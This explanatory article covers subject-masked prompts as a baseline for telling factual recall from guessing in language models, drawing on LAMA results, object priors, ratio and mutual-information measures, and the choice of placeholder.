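# Subject-masked prompts as a baseline for factual recall in language models

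## How factual recall is tested, and why a right answer may be a guess

A subject-masked prompt is a factual question with the name of the person or thing it asks about taken out. Researchers use it as a baseline. If a language model gives much the same answer with and without the name, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact. The technique grew out of attempts, from 2019 onwards, to measure how many facts language models learn from their training text.

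*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), the best known of those attempts, includes the query "Adolphe Adam died in ____." BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, fills the blank with "Paris", which is where the French composer died. The paper lists the model's log probabilities as −0.5 for Paris and −3.5 for London, the runner-up, or about 61% and 3% if these are natural logarithms.

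The model could have reached this confident answer in different ways, all of which put the same word in the blank. It may have learned a link in training between Adolphe Adam in particular and the city where he died. Or it may tend to predict "Paris" after "died in" whoever the sentence is about, which happens to be correct for Adam. Between these two possibilities, the model may infer the answer from the name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model might complete with "Sweden" because the name looks Swedish.

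### Facts as sentences with a blank

Tests of this kind treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores its facts in this form, which makes test items cheap to collect. For each relation the experimenter writes a template, a sentence with one slot for the subject and one for the object: "[X] was born in [Y]". Putting "Dante" in the subject's slot and leaving the object's slot blank gives the full prompt. The model assigns a probability to every word in a vocabulary *V*, and its prediction is the word with the highest one:

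$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o \in V} P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

Here $t_r(s)$ is the template for relation *r* with subject *s* filled in. If the prediction matches the object in the database, the fact counts as known. A model's top-1 accuracy, which many papers call precision at 1 or P@1, is the share of facts it gets right. Benchmarks usually compute it for each relation and then average over relations, so a relation with 200 facts weighs as much as one with 1,000.

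Where the blank can go depends on the model. BERT, a masked language model, learned to predict words hidden at random positions from the text on both sides, so its blank can go anywhere in the sentence. The GPT family and most of today's chat models predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, so the answer has to come last. This rules out templates like "[X] plays in [Y] position". When Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on facts in *Calibrate Before Use*, they excluded every relation whose template did not end with the object.

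*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) avoids this problem by writing out the whole sentence once for each possible answer ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu" and so on), computing the probability the model assigns to each sentence, and taking the most likely one. This works for both masked and causal models, and for answers several tokens long. It also turns an open question into multiple choice, since the model only ranks a fixed set of candidates.

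### LAMA and the lower-bound claim

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019, made this style of testing standard. It draws on four sources of facts, but most later work uses only the part called T-REx, which contains 34,039 facts across 41 Wikidata relations, with at most 1,000 facts per relation. Each relation has one handwritten template, and every answer is a single token. BERT-large scored 32.3% on T-REx, and the smaller BERT-base scored 31.1%. BERT-large reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", 34.2% on relations where many subjects share an object, such as place of birth, and 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects, such as shared borders.

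These figures are out of date. BERT-large has only 340 million parameters, and its score is no longer a good guide to what language models can recall. Researchers still disagree about what such a score means.

Petroni and colleagues held that a model's benchmark score was a lower bound on what it knows. For some relations they could find templates that worked better than the benchmark's, so a model might store a fact and still fail the item because the sentence was badly phrased. They compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for". Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked for better templates in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, by mining sentences from Wikipedia and by paraphrasing. Combining several templates per relation raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 39.6%, which they described as a tighter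 lower bound. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested many prompts for each fact and similarly concluded that models hold more knowledge than the single best template brings out.

A test score is a lower bound on the number of facts a model stores only if the test never credits the model with a fact it lacks. Better templates can help the test find stored facts it would otherwise miss, but they don't stop it from counting lucky guesses. If enough of the correct answers are guesses, the score can exceed the number of stored facts. Petroni and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they warned that BERT-large's good results did not mean it succeeded "for the right reasons", since it might only have learned which words tend to occur together.

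Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether accuracy on prompts is a lower bound on what a model knows. They studied prompts that an algorithm tunes on a separate set of known facts. As a control, they tuned such prompts for a network with BERT's architecture but random parameters, which had never been trained on text and so could not have stored any facts. The tuned prompts still drew a fair number of correct answers from it. Those answers can only have come from regularities in the facts used for tuning.

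### Why guessing pays

The simplest of those regularities is that some answers in LAMA are much more common than others. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that "jazz" is the right answer to over 70% of the items in LAMA's genre relation, so a program that always printed "jazz" would score over 70% there without reading the names. Zhong and colleagues report that the answer is "French" for 60% of the native-language items and "Antarctica" for 72% of the items that ask which continent a place is on.

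Always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0% across all 41 relations, about two-thirds of BERT-large's 32.3%. Petroni and colleagues reported this frequency baseline in their own results. Jiang and colleagues showed that its score depends almost entirely on some answers being much more common than others. When they calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averaged, so that "jazz" counted no more than any other genre, the same strategy scored only 2.2%.

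The ten-point difference between 32.3 and 22.0 is not a reliable measure of knowledge, and could be too high or too low. BERT never saw LAMA's answer key, so when it guesses, it has no particular reason to choose the benchmark's most common answer. A model may also have stored the fact that a certain trumpeter played jazz, even though "jazz" would have been a good guess.

### Majority, frequency and prior

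The subtraction is wrong because it assumes that the most common answer in the test is also the model's default. Discussions of guessing often confuse three things: the most common answer in the test set, how often an answer appears in the training text, and the model's own object prior.

The test-set majority is a property of the sample of facts, and anyone can compute it from the answer key without running a model. It can be an accident of sampling. Wiland and colleagues trace LAMA's surplus of Antarctica answers to random sampling from Wikidata, which included many obscure places near Antarctica, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island. Another sample would have produced a different majority, with no change in the model. The problem has continued since BERT. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used newer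 left-to-right models and a different collection of facts, and they dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

Training frequency, meaning how often words appear in the text a model learned from, can be counted in several ways. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large did better on objects that its training text mentions often, but they found no such link for mentions of the subject. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, separated how often an object appears with a phrase such as "was born in", regardless of the subject, from how often it appears with a given subject, regardless of the phrase. Retraining models on altered text would have cost too much, so they estimated the effects statistically from existing data and concluded that both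 kinds of co-occurrence influence the predictions of the 32 models they examined.

When a model favours an answer because it often appears with a phrase such as "was born in", the model is pulled towards that answer whatever the subject. A model might also complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" merely because the two names often appear together. This shortcut depends on the subject's name, so a test that removes the name will not expose it.

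The object prior is a model's distribution over answers when it is given the template without a subject. It depends on both the model and the template's wording. Xu and colleagues gave BERT-base the sentence "[X] is affiliated with the ____ religion" without filling in a subject, and the model put about 90% of its probability on "Christian". They call a template's tendency to favor certain answers prompt bias.

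Training frequency is one cause of the prior. Zhao and colleagues observed that GPT-3 favours answers that are common in its training text, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia". But word counts alone are not enough to work out the prior for a particular sentence, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company has the counts. The most common answer in a test set determines only how much a prior raises the model's score. For example, a model that favours "jazz" appears knowledgeable on LAMA's genre items, but the same preference would add almost nothing to its score on a balanced benchmark, where every genre is correct equally often.

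The object prior is the right measure for telling whether a model guessed, because it describes what that model would have answered if the prompt had left out the subject.

### Taking the subject out

The masked prompt measures the model's prior by removing the name from the question. "The native language of Pierre Messmer is ____" becomes "The native language of ____ is ____", and the experimenter reads the probabilities at the second blank. A placeholder fills the first blank, usually the mask token for BERT and perhaps "N/A" for other models. Suppose the model ranks "French" first for Messmer, a French prime minister. If "French" still ranks first with nearly the same probability when the name is removed, the name contributed little and the correct answer is poor evidence of recall. If "French" ranks far down the list without the name and first with it, something about the name raised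 its rank.

In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) were the first to use subject-masked prompts to diagnose factual recall. They gave BERT a prompt for each relation, such as "____ was born in ____", and found that for more than half of the relations, the resulting distribution correlated strongly with the model's predictions for real subjects.

Earlier work had already used masked prompts as baselines. In June 2019, *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* studied gender stereotypes by comparing the probability of "he" in "____ is a programmer" with its probability in "____ is a ____". That autumn, *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models* used the same kind of comparison to score whether everyday statements are true, such as the statement that a ferret is likely to be in a pet store. *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need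 Common Sense Knowledge?*, also from 2019, did not use a masked prompt, but it reported that models asked what various objects are made of kept listing general materials, with little difference between objects. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts such as "N/A was born in", using LAMA's templates, four months before Cao and colleagues published, but they aimed to correct the model's answers, not to find out which ones it had recalled.

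The method has several names because researchers came to it from many starting points. Zhao and colleagues use the term "content-free input", Cao and colleagues "prompt-only distribution", and Xu and colleagues "prompt-only querying". Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) use "subject-masked prompt" in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*. By "object bias" they mean a model's preference for some answers over others when the prompt names no subject. For example, a model may prefer "French" to "English" as the native language of an unnamed person.

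Any published measure of how much a model knows needs a subject-masked baseline, because without one the score combines recalled facts with default answers that happen to be correct. Comparisons between prompts need the baseline too. A new wording that raises the score may have brought out more stored facts, or it may only have shifted the model's default towards answers that are more often correct on the benchmark.

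The need is just as great in research on where a network stores a fact. Researchers typically start from correct answers and look for the components that produced them. Saynova and colleagues sorted such examples, separately for each model, into exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and generic language modelling. For exact recall, their results agreed with earlier work that had pointed to the MLP sublayers (the feed-forward blocks in each layer) in the middle of the network. For guesswork and heuristics, late MLP sublayers at the last token of the prompt were critical. An experimenter who pools all the correct answers is therefore averaging over different mechanisms, and may identify components that produce guesses rather than ones that recall facts.

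## What the comparison computes and what it assumes

The comparison takes two runs of the same model. Write *t* for a template, *s* for a subject and *o* for a possible answer. The full prompt yields a distribution over answers, $p(o \mid s,t)$, and the subject-masked prompt yields another, $q(o \mid t)$, which serves as the estimate of the object prior. Both have to cover the same candidate set *C*, so the experimenter takes the model's raw probabilities *P* for those answers and rescales them to sum to 1:

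$$p(o \mid s,t)=\frac{P(o \mid t(s))}{\sum_{o' \in C} P(o' \mid t(s))}, \qquad q(o \mid t)=\frac{P(o \mid t(\square))}{\sum_{o' \in C} P(o' \mid t(\square))}$$

Here $t(s)$ is the full prompt and $t(\square)$ the masked one.

The rescaling matters because, after "was born in", a model can put much of its probability on years or on "the". Suppose cities together get 20% of the raw probability without a name and 80% with one. Even if the name does not favour one city over another, each city's raw probability rises fourfold. Rescaling within the candidate set cancels that common factor.

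The experimenter can then compare the two numbers for an answer by subtracting or by dividing:

$$\Delta = p - q, \qquad \rho = \frac{p}{q}, \qquad \lambda = \log \frac{p}{q} = \log p - \log q$$

If the name has no effect, the difference Δ is 0, the ratio ρ is 1 and the log ratio λ is 0. The difference is measured in percentage points. The ratio is 2 both for a rise from 1% to 2% and for a rise from 40% to 80%. The log ratio contains the same information as the ratio, but doubling and halving change it by equal and opposite amounts (+0.69 and −0.69 in natural logarithms, used throughout), so it is better for averaging.

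The ratios for a single subject, weighted by the prior, always average exactly 1, because $\sum_o q\,\rho = \sum_o p = 1$. If the name changes the distribution at all, some answer must therefore have a ratio above 1. Evidence of recall has to come from which answer's probability rose and by how much, not from the mere existence of such an answer.

### A four-answer example

Religion is a convenient example because it has few possible answers. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses a religion relation with eight, and cautions that accuracy on such relations may partly reflect the short list of options. The example below uses four answers with made-up probabilities, each followed in brackets by its ratio to the answer's probability under the masked prompt.

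| | Christian | Muslim | Buddhist | Jewish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prompt | .70 | .15 | .10 | .05 |
| Subject A | .72 (1.03) | .14 (0.93) | .09 (0.90) | .05 (1.00) |
| Subject B | .50 (0.71) | .40 (2.67) | .06 (0.60) | .04 (0.80) |
| Subject C | .98 (1.40) | .01 (0.07) | .005 (0.05) | .005 (0.10) |

"Christian" is the top answer in every row, so an experimenter who looked only at top answers would conclude that the model gives its default answer for all three people.

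This is roughly true for Subject A. Including the name changes the probability of "Christian" by two percentage points (a log ratio of 0.03), so if A is a Christian, the correct answer is very weak evidence of recall.

Subject B's name has a large effect that doesn't show in the top answer. It raises the probability of "Muslim" 2.7-fold, a log ratio of 0.98, but "Christian" remains more probable. If B is a Muslim, an accuracy score counts this as a miss, even though the name made the right answer much more likely. The score counts it as a hit if B is a Christian, even though the name made "Christian" less likely.

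For Subject C, the model gives "Christian" a probability close to 1, but the ratio is only 1.4, about half of B's ratio for "Muslim". The difference in probability is larger for C, at 28 percentage points compared with 25 for B. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of *p* from *q* compares whole distributions by averaging the log ratio over the answers, weighting each by its probability under the full prompt. It is 0.001 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.28 for C, so C's name changed the distribution the most. Much of that change is in the answers that the name made less likely, whose probabilities fell ten- to twentyfold.

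### Why a common answer never scores high

C's ratio is low because it had almost no room to be higher. A probability cannot exceed 1, so

$$\rho = \frac{p}{q} \le \frac{1}{q}, \qquad \lambda \le -\log q$$

In the example, the ceiling is 1.43 for "Christian", 6.7 for "Muslim", 10 for "Buddhist" and 20 for "Jewish". Subject C's ratio is 98% of its maximum. If an experimenter required a ratio of at least 2 before crediting the model with recall, no Christian subject could pass, nor could any subject whose correct answer has a prior above one half. The 90% that Xu and colleagues measured for "Christian" in BERT-base would lower the ceiling to 1.11.

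This causes a problem for averages. A model that recalled everyone's religion perfectly would score much higher on Jewish subjects than on Christian ones, because the rarer answer has a lower prior and therefore more room to rise. When the prior leaves little room, there is also little margin for error. If a different placeholder had given "Christian" a probability of .75 instead of .70, C's ratio would drop to 1.31, and A's would fall from slightly above 1 to slightly below it.

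Rare answers have the opposite problem. An answer whose probability rises from 0.01% with the subject masked to 0.5% with the full prompt has a ratio of 50, but the model is still unlikely to give it. The ratio therefore means little unless the full-prompt probability is reported with it.

### What the log ratio measures over many subjects

So far *q* has been whatever the masked prompt returns. There is another natural candidate for the prior, which is the average of the model's answers over subjects. Let $\pi(s)$ be the share of each subject in some population, and define

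$$\bar p(o \mid t) = \sum_s \pi(s)\, p(o \mid s,t)$$

*Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses an average of this kind in the denominator of its score for single facts.

With this choice of prior, the log ratio connects to a standard quantity in information theory. The mutual information between two variables is the expected logarithm of their joint probability divided by the product of their separate probabilities. Draw a subject from the population, then draw an answer from the model. The joint probability is $\pi(s)\,p(o \mid s,t)$, and the separate ones are $\pi(s)$ and $\bar p(o \mid t)$. The factor $\pi(s)$ cancels, which leaves

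$$I(S;O \mid t) = \sum_s \pi(s) \sum_o p(o \mid s,t)\, \log \frac{p(o \mid s,t)}{\bar p(o \mid t)}$$

If *q* is the average of *p* over subjects, the expected log ratio equals the mutual information between subject and answer. It is zero when the model gives every subject the same answer distribution. Its maximum is the entropy of *q*, which it reaches when the model is certain of its answer for every subject. If *q* gives four answers probabilities of .70, .15, .10 and .05, the maximum is 0.91 nats, compared with 1.39 nats if the four were equally likely.

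Mutual information does not depend on which answers are correct, since the answers in the formula come from the model. A model that confidently swapped Muslims and Buddhists could score as high as one that got everybody right. Averaging the log ratio of the correct answer instead measures how much the name reduces the model's prediction loss. This average can be negative.

A masked prompt only approximates the average $\bar p$. The model processes "____ was born in ____" as it was trained to process such strings, without going through a list of people and averaging the results. Even an ideal mask-filling model would average over whatever tends to fill the first blank in its training text. That average would include "he" and "she" and weight famous people far more heavily than obscure ones, whereas a benchmark usually counts each of its subjects once. There is even less reason to expect an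 average over people from a left-to-right model given "N/A was born in".

The size of the resulting error has an exact expression. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give the identity for any substitute *q*. In the notation used here it reads

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(o \mid s,t)}{q(o \mid t)}\right] = I(S;O \mid t) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q)$$

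It follows from multiplying and dividing by $\bar p$ inside the logarithm. The KL term is never negative, so on average a masked prompt overstates how much the model's answers depend on the subject, unless its answer distribution matches the true average.

If A, B and C make up the whole population in equal shares, their average is about .73/.18/.05/.03, which is close to the masked prompt's distribution but not the same. The expected log ratio against the masked prompt is 0.154, of which 0.132 is mutual information and 0.022 is the KL term. For single answers, the error can be positive or negative, and it can even reverse the direction of the effect. B's name appears to lower the probability of "Buddhist" when the baseline is the masked prompt (a ratio of 0.60), but to raise it when the baseline is the average (1.16).

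An experimenter can avoid the placeholder by running the full prompt for *K* sampled subjects and averaging the results. Poole and colleagues show that including the subject under test in the average gives, in expectation, a lower bound on the mutual information, while leaving it out gives an upper bound. Including it also imposes a second ceiling, *K*, on the ratio, because the denominator then contains one *K*th of the numerator. With 20 sampled subjects, an answer with a prior of one in a thousand can score at most 20.

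### Evidence that models learn a prior first

The comparison assumes that models have a general distribution for a relation, separate from their answers about particular people. Training experiments suggest that they do, and that they acquire it before they learn any individual facts.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small language models on invented biographies. Their default population had 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, company and current location. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 templates for training and kept the other five for testing, so that a model could not succeed by repeating a memorized sentence. The standard model was a transformer with 44 million parameters, trained for 16,000 steps.

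They tracked the model's loss on the words that state an attribute and compared it with a "no knowledge" baseline, the loss of an ideal predictor that has the frequency of each value but no information about any individual. This baseline equals the entropy of the attribute's distribution. With 100 equally likely majors, it is ln 100, or about 4.6.

The loss fell to the baseline very early and stayed there for a long stretch, during which the model predicted about as well as anyone could without knowing who the biography was about. The model began to link people with their attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The three phases also appeared at other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network.

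Zucchet and colleagues also studied how attention changes during the plateau. Early on, when the model is about to predict an attribute, it attends mostly to the words that show which attribute comes next, and little to the name. Attention to the name grows while the loss stays flat. When they started a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already left the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

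Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed a much simpler network, a one-layer model with linear attention that has to find a subject and a relation among noise tokens and give the matching answer. They proved that if subjects greatly outnumber relations, at some point in training the model's output is close to the distribution of answers given the relation alone. At that point, a model asked for the capital of France would name some country's capital more or less at random. In their experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and up to 8 answers per relation, the loss levelled off at log 8 before it fell to zero. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects at that size, so the effect seems to extend beyond the case they could prove.

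*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses word frequency to explain why models learn the relation first. Template words recur in the biographies of thousands of people, while any one person's name is rare. In the paper's one-layer theory, each token has its own learned link to each answer, and training updates that link only when the token appears. The template's links therefore settle while the names' links are still close to their starting values, so predictions during the plateau depend almost entirely on the template.

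The test used 100,000 invented people with five attributes each and the architectures of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Pythia-160M showed the plateau. Its answers to a given template were also more alike at a checkpoint during the plateau than at the end of training, as expected if the names hardly affected the answers yet.

Trained models show a rough parallel in how they process a single prompt. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the internal state at the last token of one prompt into another prompt, layer by layer, in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France. A state copied from a prompt about the language of France can switch the output to "French" from the middle layers on. A state copied from a prompt about the capital of Japan switches it to "Tokyo" only at much later layers.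 In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the copied relation began to determine the output at layer 10 and the copied country at layer 20. Across the four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers.

So for part of the computation, the last position encodes what is being asked but not yet about whom. Agarwal did not check whether the model's state at that stage would produce the same distribution as a masked prompt.

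The training studies are better evidence that models have a prior than that any particular method measures it. The attribute values in Zucchet's biographies were all about equally common, so those models learned which answers a relation allows. A lopsided prior, like the 70% for "Christian", would have to come from text in which some answers are more common than others. Zucchet and colleagues also tested their models on 16,000 people who had never appeared in training. From about the time the models began to learn individual facts, they gave confident wrong answers about these people, though with less confidence than about people they had seen, when the sensible response would have been to fall back on the general distribution. A high ratio therefore does not necessarily indicate recall, because a name can move a model far from its prior even when the model has stored no fact about that person.

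### The assumptions behind a verdict of recall

Making a claim about recall from a ratio requires assuming that the placeholder is neutral, that the subject adds only knowledge of the individual, that the template and subject combine in a fixed way, and that agreement with the prior means no recall. Each of these four assumptions fails in some cases.

Every placeholder has associations of its own, so none removes the subject without adding something, and different placeholders give different priors in practice. "He" suggests a man, and "N/A" suggests a form or a spreadsheet. If a placeholder makes an answer more likely, that answer's prior is too high, and its ratio is too low for every subject compared with that placeholder.

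The comparison assumes that a subject adds only knowledge of the individual. This assumption fails most obviously with name cues, as when a Swedish-looking name makes the model more likely to answer "Sweden". A subject also shows what type of thing the sentence is about. Cao and colleagues found that in the minority of relations where masked and full predictions were not very similar, they differed mainly because the subject narrowed down the type of answer. Restricting the candidate set removes only some of this effect.

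Associations that have nothing to do with the relation can also distort the comparison. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a transformer, mostly in the model Pythia-2.8b. Some heads respond to the subject regardless of the relation. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". This doesn't matter when the candidates are countries. But if a person was born in one city and became famous in another, such a head could raise the score of the wrong city, and the log ratio would count that as an effect of the subject like any other.

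The assumption about how template and subject combine is the least visible of the four, because the choice of formula already contains it. Dividing by the prior makes sense if the two contributions add up on the logarithmic scale:

$$\log p(o \mid s,t) = a_t(o) + b_s(o) + \text{const}$$

If the masked prompt returns only the template's part $a_t$, the log ratio equals the subject's part $b_s$, up to a constant shared by all answers. This can be tested by comparing templates. Subject B's log ratio is 1.32 higher for "Muslim" than for "Christian", and any other template for the same relation should give the same gap, even if its prior is quite different.

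Wang and colleagues' theory gives a case in which the additive form holds exactly. In their one-layer model the contributions tend towards log frequencies, which sum to

$$\log \Pr(o) + \sum_{x \in t} \log \Pr(x \mid o) + \sum_{x \in s} \log \Pr(x \mid o)$$

plus a constant, where *x* runs over the tokens of the template and then over those of the name. Masking the subject removes the last sum and nothing else. But that sum treats the parts of a name one by one. It can express that people called Chen are often born in China. It has no term for one particular John Smith, as opposed to Johns and Smiths in general, and Wang and colleagues say that the theory does not cover how tokens combine into a larger concept. In the one case where the subtraction is exact, then, what it isolates is a name cue.

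The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Chughtai and colleagues found that separate components make separate contributions, which add up in the model's scores before these become probabilities. Some heads respond to the subject and others to the relation. After "has the capital city", the relation heads raise the scores of many cities by similar amounts, whichever country the prompt names. This looks much like $a_t + b_s$. But other heads respond to both the subject and the relation, and preliminary results suggested that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The experiments also left the subject in place, so they don't show whether replacing it with a placeholder would change the relation's contribution.

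A different rule of combination would call for a different formula. Suppose the model recalls the fact with weight *w* and otherwise falls back on its prior:

$$p = w + (1-w)\,q \quad \text{for the recalled answer, so} \quad w = \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

Subject C then scores .93 for "Christian", Subject B .29 for "Muslim" and Subject A .07 for "Christian". This measure puts C far ahead of B, whereas the ratio put B well ahead of C using the same probabilities. A well-known fact with a common answer can also score high, because this measure has no ceiling below 1. Which measure is more accurate depends on how the network combines its sources, and nobody has settled that for models in general.

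The last assumption is that a model which agrees with its prior has recalled nothing. Because of the ceiling, a small ratio can't establish this, and a top answer that matches the masked prompt's is even weaker evidence. The result can also depend on how the test is worded. When Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on only one biography per person, it got the first token of an attribute right 95.8% of the time in the sentences it had trained on, but only 15.4% of the time in new ones. With five biographies per person, accuracy on new sentences was 94.7%. The single-biography model had stored something about these people, but other wordings mostly failed to elicit it. A comparison that used a new template could easily show little effect from the names and miss what the model had stored.

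Agreement with the prior is stronger evidence of guessing when it holds across a whole test set. Cao and colleagues found correlations above 0.6 between the prior and the model's predictions in more than half of the relations, on a balanced benchmark where perfect recall would have spread the predictions evenly over the answers. They concluded that the model was mostly doing "guided guessing", drawing on the prompt's default answers with moderate influence from the subject. Such a result limits how much a model can have recalled overall, but it does not identify which correct answers were guesses.

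## Choosing what to put in the subject's place

An experimenter who removes the subject from a prompt must replace it with something, even if only a gap. Every replacement affects the model's predictions, but some distort the baseline less than others. The best choice depends on the model, the relation and the template.

Templates with the subject first and the object last, such as "[X] was born in [Y]", are the easiest to work with. The object has to come last so that a left-to-right model can predict it. When the subject comes first, deleting the name leaves a readable fragment, "was born in", whereas deleting it from "The native language of [X] is" leaves "The native language of is". Replacing the name with a pronoun only requires capitalizing the pronoun. Saynova and colleagues used this form for most of the prompts in their PrISM datasets, partly because they wanted to intervene on the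 model's representation of the subject, and the effects are simpler to trace when the subject comes first. A few of their templates put the subject later, such as "The expertise of [X] is", where replacing the name with "he" means rewriting the sentence as "His expertise is".

### Mask tokens

For BERT and other masked models, the usual choice is a single mask token, as in "____ was born in ____", which Cao and colleagues used. The same token marks missing words throughout these models' training, so the prompt resembles their training data. It also avoids adding a word that might have its own associations.

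A single mask typically fails by hiding the subject's type. "____ is located in ____" could be about a museum, a village or a mountain range, and the likely answers differ for each. When the full prompt names a museum, some of the change in the predictions would occur with any museum's name. A single mask also implies a subject one token long. Most full names are longer, so the likely fillers tend to be pronouns and short, common names.

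In their 2023 work on object bias, Wang and colleagues instead used as many mask tokens as the subject has. If a tokenizer splits "Pierre Messmer" into four pieces, the prompt becomes "The native language of ____ ____ ____ ____ is ____". The answer is then at the same position in both prompts, so the comparison doesn't mix the effect of removing the name with the effect of shortening the sentence. But the prior then varies from subject to subject. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rare ones, so a long run of masks is evidence of an unusual name. Two French politicians whose names have two and five tokens get different baselines for the same question.

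Extra mask tokens can also interfere with how a model uses the rest of the prompt. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, tested masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in a row of mask tokens over several steps. Each prompt held 50 worked examples, ten of which illustrated the rule the model had to apply, followed by a question with a one-token answer. The researchers appended increasing numbers of masks after the answer's slot and scored only the answer. The accuracy of LLaDA, which was trained from scratch as a masked diffusion model, fell steadily. Dream, which started from the weights of a left-to-right model, lost 6 to 8 percentage points with about 20 extra masks.

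Those masks came after the question, and few names need 20 tokens, so four masks in a subject's slot may do no damage. The experimenter can check this in a few runs by computing the prior with one mask, then two, then three, and seeing whether it changes.

### "N/A" and the empty string

Left-to-right models have no mask token, so they process a typed "[mask]" as ordinary text. The common alternatives are to replace the subject with "N/A", giving "N/A was born in", or with an empty string, giving "was born in". Both are quick, fit any relation and don't specify the subject's type. But they fail because they change the kind of text the model appears to be continuing. "N/A" makes the prompt look like part of a form, and starting with a verb may make it look like a caption or the end of a longer sentence.

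Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", the bracketed mask and the empty string. *RBCorr* (2026) still uses this three-way average as an existing method for comparison, while *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses only "N/A".

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much the choice matters. They corrected a model's predictions on two classification tasks with the prior from each placeholder, and recorded the accuracy in percent:

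| Placeholder | Film reviews (positive or negative) | News stories (four topics) |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| Random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Three-way average | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| Random letters and digits | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| Bracketed mask | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |

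Every placeholder gave higher accuracy than no correction, but a placeholder's performance on one task was a poor guide to its performance on the other. "The man." did best on film reviews but came seventh of nine on news stories. "Abc" beat "N/A" on reviews but was the worst choice for news. Averaging three placeholders worked better than using any one of them alone on both tasks, which is a good reason to use several. However, accuracy after correction is only an indirect test of whether a placeholder matches the model's real default, since a placeholder can help a classifier without matching it.

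A placeholder can also combine with the template to form an unintended question. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) studied a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, a form of textual entailment. With "N/A" in both slots, the prediction leaned towards "entailment". The paper attributes this to the two slots holding the same text, since any text entails itself. It reports the same problem in other tasks that compare two texts, such as spotting paraphrases. The closest parallel among factual prompts is "____ shares a border with ____", which also has the same token in both slots, although the model has to replace one of them.

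Nonsense strings aren't always neutral either. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight worked examples labelled with nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", then asked for the label of a description of a dog. Four models put 42–67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The nonsense words were in the answer's slot, so the result doesn't directly apply to a made-up string in the subject's slot. But when a prompt includes worked examples, a meaningless string that recurs in them can become part of the pattern the model continues.

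### Pronouns and generic nouns

Pronouns are a good choice for left-to-right models because "He was born in" is an ordinary English sentence opening, and they also work in masked models. A pronoun indicates the subject's broad type without naming it. Saynova and colleagues used "He" and "She" for four relations about people, "It" for a work's country of origin, "It" and "The organisation" for the place where a group was formed, and "It" and "The city" for capitals.

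Pronouns introduce gender, which is easy to handle by running the prompt with both "he" and "she" and averaging the results. They can also change the sentence's meaning, which is a less obvious problem. For example, "He died in" may continue with "1945" or "his sleep".

Saynova and colleagues' check for prompt bias flagged an answer as a likely default if it was among the ten most probable tokens after the subject's name was replaced. When the question was where a group was formed, prompts such as "It was founded in" drew mostly years. GPT-2 XL gave "London" as the place of formation of Oasis of Prejudice, a band that doesn't exist, in six query–prediction pairs. The check flagged none of them, which the researchers attribute to the prevalence of years among the top predictions. "London" could have been a default answer that years pushed out of the top ten, but the model may also have been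 influenced by "Oasis", the name of a well-known English band.

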